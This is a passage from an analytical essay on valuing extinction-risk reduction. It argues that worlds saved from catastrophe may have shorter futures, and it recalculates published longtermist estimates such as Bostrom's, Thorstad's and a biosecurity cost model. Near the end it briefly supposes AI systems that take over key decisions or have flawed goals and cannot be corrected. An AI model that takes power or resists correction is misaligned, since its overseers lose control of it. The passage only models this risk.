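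Several commenters replied with examples of brief interventions that have large effects. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt noted that birth takes up about 0.0001% of a life, yet medical care during birth can add far more than that to life expectancy. Another commenter, Larks, calculated that protecting someone for the thousandth of a second it takes a bullet to pass through them could give them another fifty years, over a trillion times as long. Grilo answered that a person about to be shot has a life expectancy of a thousandth of a second, but that is only the case if nobody steps in. The value of stepping in depends on how long the person lives afterwards, and someone who is rarely shot at will live a long time.

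Toby Crisford, another commenter, gave the most precise reply. Let p be the probability of extinction in the next year and U the expected value of everything after that year if humanity survives it. Today's expected value is (1 − p) × U, and lowering p by dp adds U × dp. If U is astronomically large and dp is not astronomically small, the gain is astronomically large.

This is the product argument again, and it holds only if saved worlds resemble the other survivors, so that U stays the same when p falls. In the two-type example, with a century in place of a year, p is 10.05% and U is 557 centuries. Reducing p to zero adds one century, not the roughly 56 that Crisford's formula gives, because more dangerous worlds then survive, which lowers U to 502.5 centuries.

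On Grilo's view, preventing extinction in 2025 barely changes the chance of reaching the distant future. Crisford objected that the risk in 2026 and later years, given survival until then, would have to rise by just enough to cancel the gain. Crisford found this very odd, and asked why getting better at preventing catastrophes in one year would make us worse at it in the next. Grilo accepted that later risk would rise, but denied that anyone would have to get worse at prevention. He argued that it is easier to move probability to a world that ends in 2026 than to one with an astronomically valuable future.

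Uncertainty about the risk is a better explanation than either of them gave. In the two-type example, the risk next century, given survival of this one, is 8.9% if nobody makes an effort and 10.05% if an effort removes all of this century's risk. The risk is higher after the effort because a larger share of the surviving worlds are of the dangerous type. The risk within each type is unchanged, and nobody has become careless. Removing this century's risk raises the chance of surviving the century by about ten percentage points, but the chance of surviving fifty centuries by only 0.05 points. Almost all of the added probability goes to futures that end fairly soon, as Grilo expected.

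### What would make a saved world end soon?

The two-type example gives Grilo's result because the cause of the danger never goes away, but his own argument doesn't mention causes. He claims that probability moves to futures close in value because they are close in value, as if closeness itself caused the shift. This reasoning fails in the earlier case of the deflected comet, because the size of the saved world's future doesn't make that future harder to reach.

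A saved world could end soon for at least three reasons. The effort may only have delayed the catastrophe, as when a truce holds for a year and the war follows. The cause may persist and produce a different catastrophe later. Or the near miss, or the steps taken to avert the catastrophe, may have done lasting damage. One commenter compared the last of these to a castaway who can either risk a dangerous voyage now or wait two months for certain rescue but permanently damage their health by waiting. For a civilisation, the equivalent might be a ban on dangerous technology that also stops people from ever settling other planets.

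How often these reasons apply is an empirical question, and Grilo offers an empirical argument. He asks for an example of any intervention whose measured effects on welfare don't fade to nothing within a few centuries, and takes the lack of one as strong evidence against lasting effects in general. Cotton-Barratt suggested saving a species from extinction, which may preserve it indefinitely, but Grilo doubted that this would permanently increase welfare. Cotton-Barratt argued more convincingly that nobody can measure effects over centuries, so the lack of an example is weak evidence. Similarly, most medical trials end within a few years, but no one concludes from this that the patients they save will die soon afterwards.

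Grilo's own estimate of the danger is also hard to reconcile with his conclusion. He puts the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at about one in ten million. If that were the true risk and it never changed, a saved world could expect to last a hundred million years. His conclusion would be easier to defend if this estimate were an average over very different types of world. For example, he might think there is one chance in ten million that the risk is 10% a year, and that otherwise it is practically zero. Every rescue would then happen in the dangerous type of world, where the survivors could expect about ten more years.

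Another commenter, Dan Keys, considered a large number of hypothetical civilisations at our level of technology. If some go on to have enormous futures, some of those will have had narrow escapes along the way. Others just like them will have been unlucky, and would also have had enormous futures if someone had saved them. Grilo thinks such cases are vanishingly rare, whereas Keys needs them to be only moderately rare, since even a small share of very long futures can dominate the average, as it did in the earlier example where danger was temporary in 18% of saved worlds. Keys is right that the share can't be zero unless narrow escapes never precede a long future. But he doesn't estimate the share, which is what he and Grilo disagree about.

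Cotton-Barratt's reply to Grilo includes the case of someone introducing a new danger with a 1% chance of ending everything at once. This lowers the expected value of the future by 1%, so removing the danger again must raise that value by the same amount. This is correct because the new danger threatens every type of world equally. In the two-type example, the loss is about five centuries. Cutting the existing risk by a tenth also removes about one percentage point on average, but gains only a tenth of a century. Refraining from adding a danger can therefore be worth about fifty times as much as removing the same amount of existing risk. The gap shrinks if the worlds where people add new dangers are already dangerous, which seems likely.

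Crisford and Cotton-Barratt both gave some weight to a conclusion close to Grilo's. Crisford thinks reducing near-term risk probably doesn't have astronomical value, because worlds with very long futures have little risk to remove unless the danger is temporary. The one-century cap rests on the same reason. Cotton-Barratt thinks that if averting extinction saves little, the most likely reason is that humanity never had a real chance of an enormous future. Both reasons concern how long the saved world lasts, so evidence can count for or against them, unlike a general rule that probability shifts to nearby outcomes.

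### Are success and choice evidence too?

Trammell ended the original post with several open questions. One is about efforts that start far back in the chain of causes, for instance by making people more cooperative in general. Such an effort prevents a war only if its first step succeeds. Is that success a sign that the saved world will do well?

We should often expect an effort to be more likely to work in a safer world, which means the worlds it saves last longer on average. In the war example, we give equal credence to a peaceful world, where the risk of a war that kills everyone is 0.1% per century, and a violent one, where it is 10%. Suppose a campaign for cooperation has a 50% chance of catching on in the peaceful world and a 5% chance in the violent one, and that if it catches on, it cuts this century's risk by the same fraction in either world. Seeing it catch on raises our credence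 in the peaceful world from 50% to 91%. If we then learn that it prevented a war that would have killed everyone, that credence drops to 9%. It would have dropped to 1% if the campaign had been equally likely to catch on in either world. The saved worlds therefore last 100 centuries on average, instead of about 20.

But that doesn't make the campaign more valuable. With constant value, it is worth exactly as much as one with a 27.5% chance of catching on in both types of world. The worlds it saves last longer because it seldom works in violent ones, which have the most risk to remove. Success would be worth far more if it changed the world's type instead of only revealing it. Permanently turning a violent world into a peaceful one would raise its expected future from 10 centuries to 1,000, whether or not a war was about to start. People who see a peace campaign succeed may find it hard to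 tell whether it changed their world's type or only revealed it.

Trammell also asks whether our own decision to reduce risk should count as evidence about the world. Under causal decision theory, we should choose the action with the best expected effects. Under evidential decision theory, we should choose the action we would be most pleased to learn we had chosen, taking into account what the choice indicates as well as what it causes. The two theories can give different answers here because careful civilisations may produce more people who work on preventing catastrophes.

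In the two-type example, suppose people like us would decide to act with a probability of 60% in the safe type and 40% in the dangerous one. The expected future is then about 601 centuries given that we act and 402 given that we don't, so an evidential reasoner sees a difference of about 199 centuries. But if acting cuts the risk by a tenth, it causes a gain of only a tenth of a century. If people instead act when they see danger, so that the probabilities are reversed, acting is evidence that we are in the dangerous type. Evidential decision theory then appears to recommend doing nothing, even though that makes no one safer.

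A common defence of the evidential theory is that our decision to act gives no evidence of danger beyond our reasons for making it. If we decided to act because we had read about pathogens, what we read is the evidence, and the decision adds nothing once we have taken that into account. This defence works only if we know our own reasons well. It would remove most of the 199 centuries in either direction and leave both theories with the causal effect.

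The saved-world mean comes from averaging the effort's effects over today's credences. A causal reasoner can do this without treating the choice as evidence of anything, so neither theory is needed to justify using that mean.

The theories may still disagree about how to count the choices of later generations. If those generations will face much the same decision and reason much as we do, an evidential reasoner can treat our choice as evidence about theirs. At a constant risk of 20% per century, cutting the risk by a tenth in this century alone is worth 0.1v. If our making that cut were conclusive evidence that every later generation would make it too, its evidential value would be about 0.56v. A causal reasoner would count the later cuts only to the extent that our example caused them.

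## Do published estimates allow for this?

The best-known estimates of the value of preventing extinction leave out both the risks that a saved world would face later and the way those risks vary with the risk that an effort removes. Some others include later risk, but none of those discussed here works out how long the saved worlds in particular would last. (Calculations that the text doesn't credit to anyone do not come from a published source.)

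### Futures that nothing interrupts

In a 2013 paper, Bostrom imagined a population of a billion living on Earth for another billion years, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. He called this estimate conservative because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds. On this estimate, cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would be worth at least a hundred million lives.

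The figure of 10¹⁶ lives assumes that humanity lasts the whole billion years. Bostrom's multiplication therefore works only for a cut in the total risk over all that time, as Thorstad (2023) points out in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. For even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving ten million centuries at a constant risk, humanity would need a risk of about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad prints 1.6). That is roughly 100,000 times lower than the 20% that many people fear, so the cut would have to be large.

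The value is very different if the same 10⁻⁸ reduction applies only to this century's risk. At a constant risk of 20% per century, survivors can expect five centuries with a billion lives in each, so the reduction is worth 50 lives. In the earlier example, with equal credence in a constant risk of 20% or 0.1%, a proportional cut that lowers risk by 10⁻⁸ on average is worth about 100 lives. Multiplying 10⁻⁸ by the mean number of future lives in surviving worlds would instead give about 5,600.

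But Thorstad's requirement is too strict for someone who is unsure about later risk. Suppose we give 1% credence to a world where the risk is 20% this century and practically zero for the next billion years. Cutting this century's risk in that world by one part in 200,000 raises our overall chance of lasting a billion years by 10⁻⁸. This doesn't require reducing the risk in distant centuries, because it is already low in that world. Bostrom's figure is therefore defensible given the right credences, but he needs to argue for them.

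Greaves and MacAskill calculate their figures in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) the same way, multiplying the number of people a region could support by the time humanity might spend there. Thorstad recalculates these figures, along with Bostrom's and one from MacAskill's later book, assuming a constant risk of extinction.

| Future | Lives if nothing interrupts it | Expected lives at 20% risk per century | Expected lives at 0.1% |
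|---|---|---|---|
| Earth (Bostrom) | 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10⁹ | 10¹² |
| Earth (MacAskill) | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹³ |
| Earth (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹³ |
| Solar System (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10²⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 10²² |
| Milky Way (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10³⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁸ |

The revised figures for the Solar System and the Milky Way are still far too high, because they are calculated as if both were already full. A civilisation with a 20% risk of extinction per century would almost certainly die out long before it had settled the Galaxy.

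Greaves and MacAskill also estimate that efforts in the 1980s and 1990s to detect dangerous asteroids had an expected cost of fourteen cents per life saved. Worlds saved from asteroids should resemble other worlds, so this estimate needs correcting only for later risk. Suppose it is based on a future of 10¹⁴ lives. The cost per life would rise to $280 if we knew that later risk was 20% per century, and to $1.40 if we knew it was 0.1%. With equal credence in each, it would be about $2.80. If the money had instead removed the same average amount of risk from a danger that is 200 times greater in the riskier type of world, the cost would be about $140. On these assumptions, asteroid detection still costs far less per life than the best global health programmes, which save a life for several thousand dollars.

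Future centuries may also hold far fewer people than they could. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, whose work Thorstad cites, project at most twenty to thirty billion more births if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, even with no risk of extinction. The argument about saved worlds would then hardly matter, because the centuries lost when those worlds end would be nearly empty. If the value of a century halved every century, the usual product in the two-type example would be about 11% too high, instead of 56 times too high.

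### A biosecurity estimate, recalculated

Thorstad works through one applied estimate in detail. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion on biosecurity to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its level. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for another million years, which makes 10¹⁶ years of life. If N is the number of biological catastrophes expected per century, L the life-years lost in one and R the proportional reduction, the cost per life-year is

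$250 billion / (N × L × R)

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated N in three ways. The spending looked worthwhile on all three, because each year of life saved would cost less than the tens of thousands of dollars that many governments are willing to pay.

Thorstad objects that the estimate ignores background risk. People saved from a pandemic can still die out in a nuclear war, so the life-years at stake depend on the total risk, r, of which the biological risk, b, may be only a small part. If the spending permanently cuts biological risk by 1%, it adds

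10¹² × 0.01b / [r(r − 0.01b)]

life-years, where 10¹² is the number in a full century. If it cuts the risk only this century, it adds 10¹² × 0.01b/r. The table gives the resulting cost per life-year, after correcting two apparent misprints in the row for Model 1.

| | Catastrophes per century | Original estimate | Permanent cut, r = 20% | Cut this century only, r = 20% | Cut this century only, r = 1% |
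|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.005 to 0.02 | $0.125 to $0.50 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 | $25 to $50 |
| Model 2 | 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million | $3,000 to $150,000 |
| Model 3 | 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

Thorstad compares these costs with about $100 per life-year for the best global health programmes. If the spending reduces risk only this century, nearly all the costs are higher, often by a factor of hundreds or more, though some would still be low enough for a government to consider worth paying.

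With a permanent cut and a background risk of 1%, Thorstad's costs are almost the same as the original ones. The match is a coincidence, so it isn't evidence that moderate background risk doesn't matter. A permanent cut is worth about 0.01b/r² centuries, and at 1% risk, 1/r² is 10,000, the number of centuries in the original estimate. The original formula multiplies a single century's reduction in risk by the whole million years. It is correct for someone certain that all danger of extinction ends with this century.

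Few people are certain of that, but it is just as hard to be certain that the danger never ends. At a constant risk of 1% per century, the chance of lasting a million years is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so Thorstad's recalculation practically rules out a civilisation that becomes safe. Apart from a brief discussion, he sets the time of perils aside in this paper, but it greatly affects the cost. With Model 3's highest biological risk, a background risk of 20% and a risk reduction for this century only, the cost is about $35,700 per life-year if the risk never falls. It drops to about $1,700 with 1% credence that all risk ends after this century, and to about $180 with 10% credence. The recalculation shows what the original estimate depends on, but it doesn't establish that biosecurity is a poor investment.

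Of the estimates here, Thorstad's comes closest to the argument about saved worlds. He notes in a footnote that N and L are strongly inversely correlated, since riskier futures hold fewer expected lives, and concludes that we have to model them together. (He also says that multiplying separate averages is right only if N × L × R never varies, though independence between the three would be enough.) But his tables treat the background risk as known, so they leave out the correlation between N and L.

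We can add it by giving equal credence to background risks of 20% and 1%, again with an average biological risk of 0.00014 that the spending reduces for this century only. If the biological risk is the same in both types of world, a life-year costs about $3,400. If it is the same share of the total risk in both, and so twenty times higher in the riskier type, a life-year costs about $18,750. Both average risks and the budget are the same in the two cases, so the whole difference comes from which worlds the spending saves.

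### Estimates that include later risk

The philosopher Christian Tarsney includes the risk of later extinction in his model. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, as Thorstad describes it, a million dollars can either buy 10,000 years of healthy life now or slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. If humanity survives, it then settles the stars in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light, with a constant annual risk r of dying out. Raising the chance of survival is the better option if r is below 0.000135, or about 1.3% per century.

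Thorstad replies that settlers would not move on immediately. If each colony takes a thousand years to mature before sending people five light-years further, humanity spreads twenty times more slowly, and the threshold falls to about 0.15% per century. With this slower expansion, the short-term option is 500 times better at the old threshold.

The number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time, so the value of the future in this model is roughly proportional to 1/r⁴. If r is a tenth of Tarsney's threshold, the long-term option is 10,000 times as good as the short-term one. A 1% credence in such a low rate is enough to make the long-term option about 100 times as good on average, provided the money raises the chance of survival by the same amount whatever r is.

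The advantage shrinks if worlds with little later risk are also safer now. Suppose the risk over the next thousand years is 1% in those worlds and 50% in the others, and the money cuts it by the same proportion in both. For the same average reduction in risk, the long-term option is only about twice as good as the short-term one. But halving the long-run rate in the safer worlds would make the long-term option another sixteen times better. In a model with such rapid growth, the correction for saved worlds can be large and still matter less than our uncertainty about r.

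Muñoz Morán's report for Rethink Priorities, discussed earlier, gives separate results for different paths of later risk, so readers can easily combine them according to their own views. For halving the risk for five years, the result is 28.6 years if the risk later falls and about 2.5 if it doesn't. Someone with 10% credence that it will fall would therefore get a weighted average of about 5.1 years. This avoids the usual error, because each result already combines the effort with the future of the same kind of world. However, both paths start with the same risk today, so the example doesn't show whether worlds in more danger now have shorter futures.

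### If survival means settling space

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, mainly ask whether humanity's survival would be good or bad. They treat a future with humanity as one in which our descendants colonise space, because nearly all expected future beings live in such futures. They therefore take the value of averting extinction to be the expected value of human space colonisation minus the expected value of what would happen after extinction, when aliens or the descendants of other animals might colonise space instead. The formula has no term for a future in which humanity survives this century but dies out before leaving Earth.

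That omission matters little if the only question is whether averting extinction is good, since a smaller chance of a good future is still good. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz also conclude that averting extinction is extremely valuable on some moral views, and that conclusion depends on the chance of reaching space.

They argue that a civilisation that has avoided extinction for long enough to colonise space is probably well coordinated, which makes its future more likely to be good. Reaching space is weaker evidence of coordination if the world had to be saved. Suppose a world is equally likely to be coordinated, with a 2% risk of extinction this century and a 60% chance of reaching space if it survives, or uncoordinated, with a 20% risk and a 5% chance. Worlds that survive without intervention reach space 35% of the time, and 94% of those that do are coordinated. Worlds saved by a proportional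 cut in risk reach space 10% of the time, and 55% of those that do are coordinated.

Two of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's other arguments depend less on saved worlds. Many efforts to prevent extinction also promote peace and cooperation, which could make an uncoordinated world better and longer-lasting. The same efforts also prevent catastrophes that would kill hundreds of millions of people without ending humanity. By their rough estimate, this adds half as much long-term value as averting extinction. Most of that benefit goes to worlds where humanity would have survived anyway.

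### Leaving the value of the future open

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asks how high the value of the long-run future would have to be to change a decision, rather than choosing a value for it. Faster science makes people healthier and richer, but it could also let terrorists engineer deadly viruses sooner. Clancy uses forecasts from a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with good records on short-term questions, debated such risks. The specialists' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do.

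One version of the model, using the specialists' forecasts, implies that speeding up science is a mistake if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. Even a world with a constant risk of 20% per century exceeds that threshold, since its survivors can expect 500 years. The threshold is much higher with the superforecasters' figures, at about 14,000 years if it rises in proportion and nothing else changes.

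At that threshold, it matters which worlds faster science would destroy. In the two-type example, the mean for surviving worlds is about 55,700 years, which would count against speeding up science. But if faster science raises the risk in proportion to the danger already present, it destroys the same mixture of worlds that a proportional cut would save. Those worlds would otherwise have lasted only about 1,000 years on average, which would count in favour. If the new danger threatens every type equally, the relevant figure is about 50,000 years, which would again count against. A threshold like Clancy's is useful because readers can compare it with their own estimate of the future, but they have to choose the right average.

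### Several courses of risk from AI

*The Economics of p(doom)*, revised in April 2026, is the most recent of these estimates. It considers AI systems that could do all economically valuable work and might take over the most important decisions. If this went well, the economy would grow by 30% a year instead of 1.75%. The paper calculates how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in return, for several ways the risk might develop. The results below are for a planner who discounts future welfare by 3% a year and for whom extra consumption loses value fairly quickly as consumption rises.

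| Course of extinction risk | What the planner would accept |
|---|---|
| A single risk at the moment of takeover | A risk of up to 0.28% |
| Certain extinction at a later date | A date at least 196 years after takeover |
| A 0.003% risk at takeover, then possible extinction 50 years later | Up to a 1.2% chance of the later extinction |
| An annual risk that rises with consumption towards a ceiling | A ceiling of up to about 0.009% a year |
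| An annual risk that keeps rising with consumption | None |

In the first case, humanity faces no further risk once it has survived the takeover. The paper notes that a constant background risk would only raise the discount rate. At a discount rate of 3%, that makes little difference. A future of constant value is worth 33 years of present welfare without background risk and 31 years with a background risk of 20% per century. If the discount rate were 0.2%, the lowest that the paper considers, the same background risk would reduce the value from 500 years to about 236. The argument about saved worlds barely affects a model with heavy discounting, but only because such a model gives little weight to anything after the next century or so. Many people who value the long-term future reject such heavy discounting.

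The paper also calculates how much consumption a planner would give up to avoid these risks if extra consumption kept more of its value. This planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to avoid a 10% risk at takeover, and 93.9% to avoid both that risk and a 10% chance of extinction 50 years later. Neither figure measures the value of avoiding the immediate risk while the later one remains, which is the situation of a world saved at takeover.

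The two dangers probably also share a cause. The immediate one comes from AI systems with harmful goals, and the later one from systems that start with good goals but can't be corrected when those goals turn out to be flawed. Suppose each risk is 1% if AI is easy to control and 19% if it is hard, and the two cases are equally likely, so that each risk averages 10%. Worlds that avoid a takeover without help then face a later risk of about 9%, while worlds saved by a proportional cut in the immediate risk face about 18%. *The Economics of p(doom)* doesn't separate these groups. Forethought made such a separation in its 2025 example of well-run and badly run worlds, but that example concerned how good the future is, and it was an illustration rather than an estimate of what any particular effort achieves.

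### What readers need from an estimate

A published estimate usually gives the average risk, the average amount by which an effort reduces it, and the expected size of the future. Suppose an effort cuts this century's risk from 10% to 9%, and surviving worlds hold 5.4 × 10¹² future lives on average. The usual calculation multiplies the reduction of one percentage point by that average, which gives 54 billion lives.

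To correct this, a reader needs to know the present risk in the type of world that holds most of the value, and how much of that risk the effort removes. Call the average risk a, the present risk in the valuable type s, and the amount that the effort removes there d. If nearly all the value lies in that type, the effort is worth about

surviving-world mean × (1 − a)/(1 − s) × d

The middle factor is usually close to one, so we are roughly multiplying the average future by the risk removed in the valuable type, instead of the average risk removed. This version works however the effort varies between types, and the odds rule is its special case for a proportional cut.

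Suppose the valuable type now faces a 2% risk. If the effort removes a tenth of that risk, it is worth about 10 billion lives, less than a fifth of the usual product. If it removes half, perhaps because safeguards work best where governments already cooperate, it is worth about 50 billion. If it removes none, it is worth almost nothing, however much it reduces risk elsewhere.

The correction can also raise the estimate. If the valuable type is one where the risk is 20% now and almost disappears afterwards, removing a tenth of that risk is worth about 122 billion lives, more than twice the usual product.

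An estimate also needs an explicit figure for the later risk in the valuable type, because the size of the future depends on it. With ten billion lives in each century, a later risk of 0.01% per century gives that type about 10¹⁴ lives, and a risk of 0.1% gives it a tenth as many. If the published average is based on the lower risk and a reader believes the higher one, all the results above fall by about a factor of ten.
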